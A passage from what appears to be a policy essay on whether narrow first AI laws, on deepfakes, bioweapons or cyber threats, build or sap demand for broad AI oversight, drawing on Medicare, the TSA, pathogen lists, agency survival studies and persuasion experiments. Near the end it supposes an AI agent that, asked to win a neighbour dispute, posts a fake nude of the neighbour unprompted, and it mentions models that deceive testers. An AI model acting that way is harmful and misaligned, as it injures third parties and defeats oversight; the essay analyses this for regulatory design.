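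Other causes had little to do with Medicare. By 1965 most working families had tax-favoured insurance through an employer, which would have weakened a campaign for universal cover even without Medicare. Marmot and Sullivan (2017) cite polls in which a very large majority of Americans thought the health system was in crisis, and a majority wanted to extend Medicare to younger people or adopt a system like Canada's. The public still seems to have wanted wider cover, but the people best placed to turn that wish into law had less reason to fight for it.

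The record also looks better if we count other programmes. The 1965 law created Medicaid, which insures poor people through the states. Between 1984 and 1990 Congress made the states cover many more pregnant women and children. In 1997 it created a separate programme for children whose families earned slightly too much for Medicaid, and Obama's law offered Medicaid to more poor adults from 2010 onwards. The share of children without insurance fell from about 14% in 1997 to about 5% by the mid-2010s. Children did come next, as Ball had hoped, but it took decades, and most of them got cover through a programme for the poor, the kind that is easier to cut. In 2025 Congress passed a law that reduced Medicaid spending, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the law as a whole to leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034.

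Critics of starting small can fairly cite Medicare as a first step that never led to universal coverage. But Truman's larger plan had covered nobody, and nothing in the politics of 1965 suggests that Congress would have passed it.

Canada is a more useful comparison, because its reformers also started small. Saskatchewan began insuring all its residents for hospital care in 1947, and every province did the same by 1961. Cover for doctors' bills followed across the country by the early 1970s. Canadian reformers first covered one service for everyone, so nobody who wanted the second step already had it, whereas American reformers gave much fuller cover to one group.

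Something similar could happen with AI. Hospitals that fear cyberattacks and parents who fear deepfakes are sympathetic and easy to organise. If each group gets its own body, those still asking for broad oversight will mostly be people worried about a danger that has few victims so far. A law on the Canadian pattern would put one duty on every developer of advanced AI, such as reporting serious incidents of any kind, and add further duties later. It might be harder to pass than a law against deepfakes, but it would not lead the most persuasive campaigners to stop. Researchers have also tested in experiments whether ordinary voters lose interest after a partial success.

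### A wide mandate with a narrow budget

Congress gave the TSA a wide mandate at the start. President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The law made the new agency responsible for security in all modes of transport, including railways, buses and pipelines as well as aviation.

But its urgent deadlines all concerned airports. The agency had one year to put federal screeners at more than 400 airports, and until the end of 2002 to start screening all checked bags for explosives. It hired more than 50,000 people to do this. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks reported that over 90% of the agency's $5.3 billion annual spending went to aviation, "to fight the last war".

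The proportions have hardly changed since. For the 2027 financial year the agency asked Congress for $11.7 billion, with a focus on screening technology and staffing, according to Airport Industry-News' *TSA sets out 11.7bn budget request for 2027 to facilitate technology upgrades*. The surface transport line in the Department of Homeland Security's budget documents has been around $150 million a year in the mid-2020s, a little over 1% of the agency's total. Some of the rest pays for headquarters and for background checks on workers in several industries, but the great majority goes to aviation.

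Attacks on other kinds of transport did little to shift spending away from aviation. Bombers killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and 52 people on London's public transport in 2005. In 2007 Congress ordered the TSA to write security rules for railways, public transport and long-distance buses, including rules on staff training. The agency issued the training rule in 2020, more than a decade after the deadline.

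One cause is that screening requires a very large workforce, and the agency must pay it before doing anything else. At a House hearing in April 2026, the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, said that three government shutdowns since October had lasted 109 days in total, according to *Administration Officials Discuss DHS Shutdown and FY27 Budget Request at House Hearing*, from AAAE, an association of airport executives. Shutdowns had delayed nearly $1 billion in pay. Almost a quarter of screening officers were leaving, and a replacement took four to six months to hire and train. A manager in that position will probably spend any extra money on checkpoints.

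Air passengers also pay a security fee on each trip, a source of money that railways lack, although McNeill complained that Congress had diverted about $1.6 billion of it to reduce the deficit. Airlines, airports and millions of travellers notice at once when screening goes badly, while hardly anybody notices that a rule on training for train drivers is missing.

Part of the imbalance is sensible. A commuter railway that searched every passenger would no longer be useful, and local governments and private companies own most of the system and employ their own police. Federal grants for public transport security also come from a different agency's budget, so the share of the TSA's money that goes to aviation overstates how much the government neglects other transport. But it does show that a legal duty to protect all transport did not, by itself, lead anyone to pay for that protection.

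The wide mandate did prove useful in one crisis. For years the TSA had offered pipeline companies voluntary security guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline staff had shrunk to one person. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the company shut the line down. Within three weeks the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. It could do this without a new law because Congress had given it authority over pipelines twenty years earlier.

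An AI regulator might easily end up in the same position. Suppose a law gave it authority over every serious harm from advanced AI, but its money came from a programme to test whether models could help people make bioweapons. Its managers would hire biologists and buy laboratory time, and a few employees would work on loss of control in whatever hours were left. If a model then escaped its developers' control, the regulator could legally issue orders quickly, as the TSA did with pipelines, but it would have hardly any specialists who knew what to order. Advocates who win a wide mandate would do well to ask for a separate budget line for loss of control, and for staff whose jobs depend on that work.

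### A list of pathogens and what falls outside it

In 1995 the police arrested an American microbiologist who had bought three vials of plague bacteria by misrepresenting why he wanted them. Under the law at the time, such bacteria were easy to buy. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health, and to register anyone who transferred them. The department passed the job to the CDC. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use, and brought in the Department of Agriculture to cover diseases of animals and plants. The two departments now run the Federal Select Agent Program together.

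Congress widened this programme after a disaster, as it did with the FDA, but each change kept it centred on the list of dangerous pathogens.

The two departments decide what goes on the list by issuing regulations, after a period for public comment. For threats to people, the law requires the health department to consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, how it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. A laboratory that wants a listed agent must register, describe its planned work and pass an inspection. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. The laboratory needs permission for each transfer and must report every theft, loss or accidental release. Officials can suspend or revoke its registration, and serious violations can lead to fines or criminal prosecution.

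The Federal Select Agent Program does its original job fairly well. According to the programme, 230 organisations and 8,902 people had permission to work with the agents at the end of 2024. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and barred 18 people from access. Since 2003 they have confirmed no thefts from a registered organisation, and no member of the public is known to have fallen ill because of this work. Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases in 2024, and most of the releases were probably minor exposures of staff.

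Officials can change the list, but slowly. The law requires them to review it every two years, yet the latest review began with a notice in 2020 and ended with final rules in December 2024. The Department of Agriculture explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it had started the review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the two-year requirement doesn't limit how long a review can take.

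The review also removed five agents from the list, leaving the 63 that the Federal Select Agent Program now regulates, and moved Nipah virus into the top tier, for agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm. APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, said the removals would help research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Three of the five were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a disease of livestock and people. Laboratories had registered these three with the CDC more often than any other agents, so removing them may reduce the programme's work considerably. Officials can also use a law's widening clause to narrow its scope, sometimes for good reasons.

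The list covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory can't avoid the rules by ordering the virus as synthetic DNA. It also covers genetically modified versions of listed agents. But it leaves out other organisms, however dangerous, including newly designed ones. The virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic is not on the list. The list does include hybrids made by deliberately adding virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus to the Covid virus, but that entry would not cover a Covid virus made more dangerous by another method.

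According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research unless the select agent rules apply.

The White House has been trying to go beyond lists. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy on dangerous research, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, but it took more than fourteen months. Officials approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move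 from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research.

The new policy judges an experiment by what it might produce, whichever organism it starts with. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, or making it resistant to treatment. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel first reviews any project that might lead to such a result. The ban explicitly covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

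| | Select agent list | 2026 research policy |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the rules into play | Possessing, using or transferring one of 63 agents and toxins | Research that could lead to one of seven dangerous outcomes |
| Who must comply | Almost any laboratory, whoever pays for it | Agencies, institutions and researchers that use federal life sciences money |
| Main sanctions | Loss of registration, fines, prosecution | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it |
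| An organism nobody has listed | Outside | Inside |
| Designing an organism on a computer | Outside | Allowed, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part |

The wider rule is also weaker, because the government could attach conditions to its own money without asking Congress but could not impose them on a private company. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. Thirty years after Congress ordered the list, the strongest federal powers over laboratories still apply to the agents that officials have named.

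AI exposes this gap. If a researcher designs a new pathogen with software and then applies for federal money to make it, the 2026 policy applies, but it does not prohibit the design work or the development of software that could do it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous projects. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the subject. Funding agencies have until January 2027 to publish guidance on the whole policy, and in September two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, were still collecting comments on what it should contain.

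The 2009 tobacco law shows the value of letting a regulator add new products by rule, and the pathogen law contains a similar power. Officials have used it to add agents, including the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They have not used it to cover a new kind of danger, such as a method of designing pathogens, because the law lets them add only agents and toxins. An AI law that let a regulator add new weapons to a list would have the same limit. The regulator could add nerve gas to a list that began with anthrax, but not a model that deceives its testers, because such a model is not a weapon.

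A list has advantages, though. A laboratory manager can tell in a minute whether a bacterium is on it, while a general test such as "could result in significant negative societal consequences" leaves room for years of argument. Courts and companies prefer lists, and legislators may pass one when they would reject a general test. The sensible compromise may be a list backed by a general test, so that officials can act on an unlisted danger first and update the list afterwards.

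### Agencies that close

Discussions of lock-in tend to assume that the institution will survive. That assumption seemed safe for a long time, largely because of Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Kaufman compared the organisations inside a set of federal departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27, or about 15%, had disappeared fifty years later.

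In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) showed that Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed any agency that was created and abolished between them, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1950. He also looked only at cabinet departments, where agencies may last longer than elsewhere, and he did not test statistically what made an agency more likely to close.

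Lewis used the government's manual, which lists current agencies and, in an appendix, those that have ended. He counted 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory, international, educational and research bodies. Of these, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gave the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his paper.

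Some of the work of those 251 agencies continued. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff carried on with some of the work, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and gave its remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The government rarely gives up a function altogether, as Lewis acknowledges, so his figure exaggerates how much public work stops. But he argues that reorganisation matters because an agency's location determines who can influence it, and because policy usually changes too.

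For the narrow-first strategy, the causes are more useful than the total. Lewis estimated how different conditions changed an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the rate by about 67%. The rate was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. Agencies were most at risk when one party had created them while in full control and the other party then took full control. These agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. War also raised the rate, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

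Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. This matters for AI because the British and American governments both set up their AI institutes by executive decision. Part of the difference may reflect the kind of agency Congress chooses to legislate for, but a statute also protects an agency directly, because a president needs Congress to abolish it. In a later paper, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies last longer if Congress shields them from presidential control, for instance by putting a commission in charge. That shield is weaker now than in the period he studied, because since 2025 the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss members of several such commissions while they challenged their removal in court.

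Good work does not seem to protect an agency much from closure. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found no link between missing performance targets and a higher risk of closure. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention, and the replacements performed no better. An AI body that became well known under one government may therefore be at some risk of closure under the next.

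Supporters outside the government do more to help an agency survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its active network of supporters. The Office of Technology Assessment is the most worrying example for an AI institute because its experts advised Congress on new technology. It had well-informed admirers but no large group of people who depended on it, and Congress closed it in 1995 to save money.

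An AI institute that tests models for a few companies has a similarly small base of support. The companies may value its tests, but if they are its only organised supporters, it will be reluctant to ask for powers they oppose. This is a reason to favour a first task that helps many people directly. A cyber body that protected local hospitals and water companies would have defenders in every constituency, as the CDC had in state health departments.

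### The precedents people remember

Studying only agencies that became famous by growing, as the CDC did, also makes it hard to tell why they grew. Suppose a government founded 100 bodies for one task each, and 60 closed, 35 kept the same task and 5 grew into broad institutions. A historian who studied the five would find an able official, a vague mandate and a timely crisis in each. But some of the other 95 probably had an able official and a vague mandate too, so the historian would need to examine them before saying that either made a difference.

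Lewis suspects that memory distorts our view of agency survival in the same way. People think agencies founded before 1946 were durable, he writes, partly because they remember the ones that still exist. Few now remember the U.S. Railroad Administration, the U.S. Shipping Board or the Grain Futures Administration.

Counting only surviving agencies can also hide a narrow mission that became broad, because the work may continue under a new agency. The Grain Futures Administration began in 1922 by supervising trade in contracts for future deliveries of grain. In 1936 Congress extended its work to cotton and other farm products and renamed it. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which took over the work and now also supervises contracts on oil, metals and interest rates. An AI body might likewise close while its work continued and expanded under another name, which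 would suit advocates just as well.

Examples of failure need the same caution. People cite Medicare and the TSA so often because each disappointed somebody, and a sample of disappointments would make lock-in look inevitable. Lewis's data would not settle the matter, because he recorded whether agencies ended, not whether their missions grew. He suggests that an agency whose mission changes enough might count as terminated, but advocates of the narrow-first strategy would count the same change as success. A better test would cover every federal body that Congress or a president created in, say, the fifty years after 1930 to address one named threat. Researchers would follow each one for thirty years, including any successor that took over its work, and record whether it had taken on a different kind of threat.

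## Whether a first rule raises or lowers demand for the next

A narrow mission can last because the people who might have widened it stop asking for more, as happened with Medicare once older Americans had their own insurance. The fourth step of the narrow-first strategy assumes that voters and politicians will instead want more AI oversight after the first law passes.

A first rule could build momentum if a legislator who has voted for a deepfake law gets used to regulating AI and finds the next vote easier. It could instead breed complacency if people hear about the law, conclude that the government has dealt with AI, and turn to something else. Researchers have found some evidence for each effect, mostly in studies of personal favours and climate policy.

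### Small requests and large ones

The classic evidence for momentum comes from two experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In one, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their home listing all their household products. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who got only the second call.

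In the other experiment, a researcher asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. An unrelated small request, such as signing a petition about keeping California beautiful, still raised agreement to nearly half. The last result looks encouraging for anyone who hopes that a deepfake law will prepare people for a law on something else.

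Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and later experiments found it to be much weaker. A 1983 meta-analysis of fifteen years of research, by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, found that the average effect was small and that some experiments showed the opposite. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), also a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people agreeing. The effect appeared only for causes that benefit others, and was stronger when people got no reward for agreeing the first time. Legislators usually expect some credit for a popular vote, so the effect may be weak in politics.

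Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that the results are mixed because a small request sets off several psychological processes at once. People may come to see themselves as the kind of person who helps, or want to be consistent, but they may also resent the pressure. Whether the second request succeeds depends on which reaction is strongest.

People can also be more likely to accept a small request after refusing a large one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders, and everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip. According to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology,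 researchers who repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people on a German campus found almost the same pattern. The usual explanation is that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

A direct campaign might hope for roughly this "door-in-the-face" effect if it asks for a ban on superintelligence and gets a narrower security law. But the 1984 meta-analysis found an equally small correlation of 0.15. It also found that the effect worked only when the smaller request came soon after the larger one, and legislatures rarely move that quickly.

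Both sets of experiments also involve one person doing a favour for another. Voters do nothing when a legislature passes a law, so they have no earlier act to be consistent with. The lawmakers ControlAI recruited are a closer match, because they signed a mild statement and many seem to have later signed a letter asking for a ban. But nobody knows how many would have signed the letter if ControlAI had shown it to them first.

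### When a mild policy weakens support for a stronger one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came much closer to the question in 2019, when they tested whether one policy reduces support for another. They asked participants to imagine that they were policymakers and described two ways to cut carbon emissions. One was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon. The other was a nudge, a measure that steers people without forcing them. Power companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan, and anyone could opt out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be offered either the tax alone or both policies.

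In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when the nudge was available, even though they were free to choose both. The researchers then ran several more experiments that varied the wording, subject and order.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
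| 800 people online, mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, description stressing the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people online, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, nudge about retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people online, varying which policy came first | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school, varying which policy came first | 76% | 59% |

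The figures for the 1,208 people and the graduates cover only the questions on climate. In the questions on retirement, a nudge towards private saving similarly reduced support for a larger social security programme. That drop was smaller among the graduates and could have been due to chance. About half of the graduates had worked on public policy, so experience did not prevent the effect.

Some of these results are uncertain. Many of the groups had about 200 members, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 14 percentage points but not much less. Neither drop in the 800-person experiment was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Pooling the climate experiments gave a clearer result, a standardised effect of 0.30, usually considered small to moderate. All the decisions were hypothetical, so no one had to pay the tax.

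Hagmann and colleagues suspected that the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much, and tried to correct this in their last experiment. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the nudge first. Support was 72% when the researchers told people, before they decided, that the nudge would do little because most emissions come from other sources, and 73% when they instead pointed out that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

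Advocates could use the same method. If they say plainly that a bioweapons rule does nothing about AI systems that resist correction, they may keep support for the rule and lose less support for wider powers. Samin argued for openness because hidden motives damage trust, and this experiment suggests that openness also helps with voters who don't suspect a hidden motive. But a government that has just passed a law has a strong reason to present it as a solution, and voters may hear the minister's account far more often than the advocate's.

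The order of the questions also matters. About 86% of people supported the nudge whether they considered it before or after the tax, but considering the nudge first lowered support for the tax. This favours the direct campaign, since asking for the demanding policy first does not seem to reduce support for the modest one.

The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, an unrelated policy, so complacency seems to depend on whether people think both policies address the same problem. Voters who see a deepfake law as a law about AI might feel that the government had dealt with runaway AI, while those who see it as a law about sexual images probably would not. But supporters of the narrow-first strategy want voters to see it as AI regulation, because otherwise it sets no precedent for broad oversight. That view of the law could therefore build momentum for broad oversight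 but also make voters complacent.

### Doing your own part

Actions that people take themselves can also reduce support for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can* (2017) reported that Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford University, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. All of them were asked about raising a tax on carbon emissions, and half were also given a checklist to mark the ways they had saved energy. People who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax.

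Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. This suggests that people lose interest when they feel they have made enough progress, and that a trivial step may not give them that feeling. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people less supportive, but the results were inconclusive. He told Scientific American that messages about saving energy at home "can actually deplete our political will".

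*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate* (2022), a later experiment with people in agriculture, reported a similar loss of support after respondents thought about cheap ways to cut their own emissions. Gao (2019), by contrast, found that people who adopted low-carbon technology became more concerned about climate change. Both findings could be true, because concern about climate change is not the same as support for a particular tax.

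Averaged over many studies, these effects largely disappear. Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, found that after people took one green action, the average effect was −0.01 on their support for policy and −0.03 on their other green behaviour. People became slightly more likely to say that they intended to do something else (0.17), but a later meta-analysis with 26,613 participants found strong evidence of no effect on what they actually did. An average near zero may still hide gains in some settings and losses in others, but it shows that neither prediction holds as a general rule.

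Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal, as Leahy did when he called a deepfake law a first step. The advice is sensible, but following it gives up some of the political advantage of a narrow law, because opponents also hear about the larger goal.

Evidence on voluntary regulation by companies is also relevant, because AI companies often make safety commitments before governments act. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes by businesses made all three groups less likely to seek strict rules, especially when every company in an industry took part. A campaign for broad oversight would depend on these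 groups. If even activists, who care most, demand less after an industry makes voluntary commitments, they may well also demand less after a first law passes.

Other researchers have found that companies can raise support for legislation by changing their own behaviour. In two studies of practices such as selling eggs from cage-free hens, news of such changes sometimes made people more willing to require them by law, though the effect varied with people's politics. Perhaps the changes showed people that the practice was affordable, or alerted them to a problem. An AI company that accepted outside inspections might have the same effect.

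### How clean energy firms came to support carbon pricing

The most successful example of a small policy leading to a larger one depended more on business interests than on public opinion. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and colleagues pointed out that governments with a carbon price had usually supported clean energy first, through subsidies or rules requiring utilities to buy renewable power. That support created companies, investors and workers who would gain if fossil fuels became more expensive. Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner developed the argument in 2017, with California and the European Union as their main examples.

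California shows how a first rule can raise demand for the next. In 2002 it began requiring utilities to buy more renewable electricity, and in 2006 it passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Two oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, led the funding for a 2010 ballot measure that would have suspended the 2006 law. Investors in clean technology, an industry that had barely existed ten years earlier, helped pay for the opposing campaign, and voters rejected the measure by about 62% to 38%. The state's carbon market started in 2013.

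Michael Pahle and colleagues set out a more general version in 2018, drawing on Germany and California to ask what stops governments from adopting stricter climate policy and how an earlier policy can remove the obstacle. Subsidies can create supporters, as in California, and can also lower the price of solar panels, so that a carbon tax hurts consumers less. An early policy may also give officials the data and experience to run a stricter one.

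Early support for clean energy does not always lead to carbon pricing. The United States has subsidised wind power through the tax system since 1992 and still has no national carbon price. In 2025 Congress cut the tax credits for wind and solar, although many of the new projects were in the districts of members who voted for the cuts. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warned that industries may capture excessive subsidies and that governments may become locked into particular technologies. California and the European Union already had unusually green voters, which may explain both their subsidies and their carbon prices.

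Clean energy companies had a great deal to gain from the next law, unlike the older Americans whom Medicare covered. A narrow AI law is therefore more likely to lead to broad oversight if it creates organisations that would benefit from broad oversight.

### Whether evaluators, auditors and security firms could do the same

A narrow AI law could lead to several kinds of organisation. A biosecurity law might create work for people who test models for dangerous knowledge, and for companies that screen orders of synthetic DNA. A cyber law would benefit security firms. Either law could require outside auditors to check what developers report.

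Evaluators and auditors have the clearest interest in wider rules. If the law requires a test for biological risk, an evaluator would like it to require tests for deception and resistance to shutdown too, because the same firm could sell them all. Security firms have a weaker interest, because their customers are mostly potential victims of attacks, and a rule about misaligned systems might bring them little business. DNA screening companies have almost no interest in wider rules.

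However, solar companies gain when governments restrict competing fossil fuels, whereas evaluators depend on AI developers continuing to train new models. Evaluators would probably support a law that required more testing and oppose one that stopped development, since a ban would leave them little to test. The closest equivalent to a solar company may be a business that sells specialised AI, such as software for reading medical scans, and would face less competition if governments limited general systems. But many such businesses build their products on general models and would not want to lose them.

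Developers also pay for much of the testing, which may make testers reluctant to ask for rules that developers oppose. In 2000, large American accounting firms fought a federal proposal to stop them from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Congress banned most of these sales in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. A narrow AI law could reduce the problem by letting the regulator choose the testers and pay them from a charge on developers, though testers would then have more reason to please the regulator.

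Another problem is that AI testing is a tiny industry next to the companies it tests. METR, one of the best-known evaluators of advanced models, is a small non-profit, whereas the investors who defended California's climate law had billions of dollars in clean technology. A legal testing requirement could make the industry grow, but California's renewable energy rule came eleven years before its carbon market, and advocates who expect very capable AI within a few years may not have that long.

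The argument about costs is more promising. If a cyber law led developers to install software that records everything an AI agent does on a network, a later rule against agents acting outside their instructions would be cheaper to obey, and companies would have less reason to resist it. This would work even if no evaluator or security firm lobbied.

### Dickens and the problem of cause

Dickens thinks weak AI rules might make politicians more open to strong ones, or might cause what he calls regulation fatigue, in which people ask why more rules are needed when some already exist. After a brief review of the research, he considered the evidence inconclusive, because he found some weak rules that led to strong ones and others that did not. The most rigorous relevant research he knew of was the 1983 meta-analysis of foot-in-the-door experiments.

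His conclusion seems right, but that meta-analysis is not the best evidence for it. The experiments on carbon taxes and voluntary programmes are more relevant because they concern public policy rather than personal favours. They tend to suggest that a first measure makes people complacent and lowers demand for the next, while the history of clean energy tends to suggest that early measures build momentum for later ones.

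Dickens writes that the public already supports strong AI regulation, so he expects any shift in attitudes to matter among politicians. If he is right, a loss of public support like the one in the carbon tax experiments might still leave a majority in favour. The greater risk would be that legislators consider the matter finished and use their limited time for something else. Only the experiments on voluntary programmes included officials, and those officials became less interested in strict rules.

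Dickens warns that one shift in attitudes may produce both a weak rule and a later strong one. The cause is also unclear when no stronger rule follows, because the weak rule may have satisfied everybody or voters may never have cared much.

Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing places where a first rule narrowly passed with places where a similar one narrowly failed. Public attitudes in the two groups should be similar, so a later difference in demand for further rules would probably come from the first rule. American states introduce many AI bills, but popular ones are seldom decided by a few votes, and it would take years to see the effects.

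### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a survey experiment in 2025 or 2026 on whether news of one AI rule changes support for wider regulation. It would not be hard to run. Researchers would take a representative sample of adults and randomly give each person one of four short news stories:

1. A story about the dangers of AI-assisted bioweapons that mentions no law.
2. The same story, adding that the government has just passed a law against them.
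3. The same story and law, with a sentence explaining that the law does not cover AI systems that act against human wishes.
4. The same story and law, with a quotation from a minister who calls it a first step towards overseeing all advanced AI.

Participants would then say whether they supported a regulator with power over advanced AI, whatever the kind of harm. One group must read the story without a law, because reading about bioweapons might itself raise support for regulation, and researchers could otherwise mistake that effect for the effect of the law. A second version could use deepfakes instead, to test whether the choice of first threat matters.

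Groups of 200 would be too small. If about 60% of people supported a broad regulator, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They should also measure something that takes more effort than answering a form, such as whether people send a message to their representative. They should contact the same people again a few months later, since campaigners would learn very little from an effect that lasts ten minutes.

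If support fell after the plain news of a law but not after the version that explained its limits, advocates could pursue a narrow law without losing much support, provided they were clear about what it leaves out. If support fell in both cases, campaigning directly for broad oversight would look better. If it rose, that would be the first direct evidence that a first AI law builds momentum for further ones.

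The same experiment would probably be more informative with legislative staff and local officials than with voters, but recruiting enough of them would be harder. Neither version could show what evaluators or other companies would do once a law gave them something to gain. Researchers would have to track what happens after real laws pass to learn that.

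## What deepfake, biological and cyber bodies can do about systems that act on their own

Even if a first law leaves people wanting more, the body it creates may have the wrong tools for the larger danger of AI systems that act on their own. By December 2026, governments had rules or public bodies for deepfake, biological and cyber threats, the three that advocates most often propose to start with. Most of these powers are aimed at people who abuse AI. Some would be much more useful than others against a system that ignored its instructions, and several incidents in 2026 gave some idea of which.

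### Deepfakes: taking down pictures and banning tools

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025. According to The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made image that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. Websites and apps that host users' content must also give victims a way to request an image's removal, and must delete the image and any identical copies they know about within 48 hours of a valid request.

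The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). Soon afterwards the agency warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude (FTC, 2026). A violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, but the FTC told these companies that its warning letter was not a formal finding against them. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain. The agency does not appear to have announced a fine or a lawsuit under the Act so far.

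FTC staff accused the nudify companies of giving victims no way to request removal. The staff did not order anyone to withdraw the software, because the part of the Act they enforce covers what a site publishes, not what a tool can make. A company that added a working complaint form could comply with that part and keep selling the tool.

Enforcing the removal rules takes patience more than technical skill. Staff check that a form exists and that a picture disappeared within two days, which doesn't require access to an AI model. The agency's investigators are good at catching businesses that cheat people. In October 2026 they got a court to shut down an Ohio firm that had allegedly taken more than $60 million from victims of sexual blackmail for help it often didn't provide. According to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*, investigators had posed as victims to record its sales tactics.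 They brought the case under older consumer laws. The same skills would help against an AI company that lied to its customers, but they wouldn't help find out whether a model was hiding something from the company.

Suppose a user told an AI agent to win a dispute with a neighbour, and the agent made and posted a fake nude of the neighbour without being asked to. The website would have to remove the picture regardless of who or what had posted it. Prosecutors would have more trouble, since they must prove that somebody knowingly published it. The FTC might pursue the developer under its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices, which long predates the Act. But the Act would not help FTC staff learn why the agent had done this or whether the same model was doing it elsewhere.

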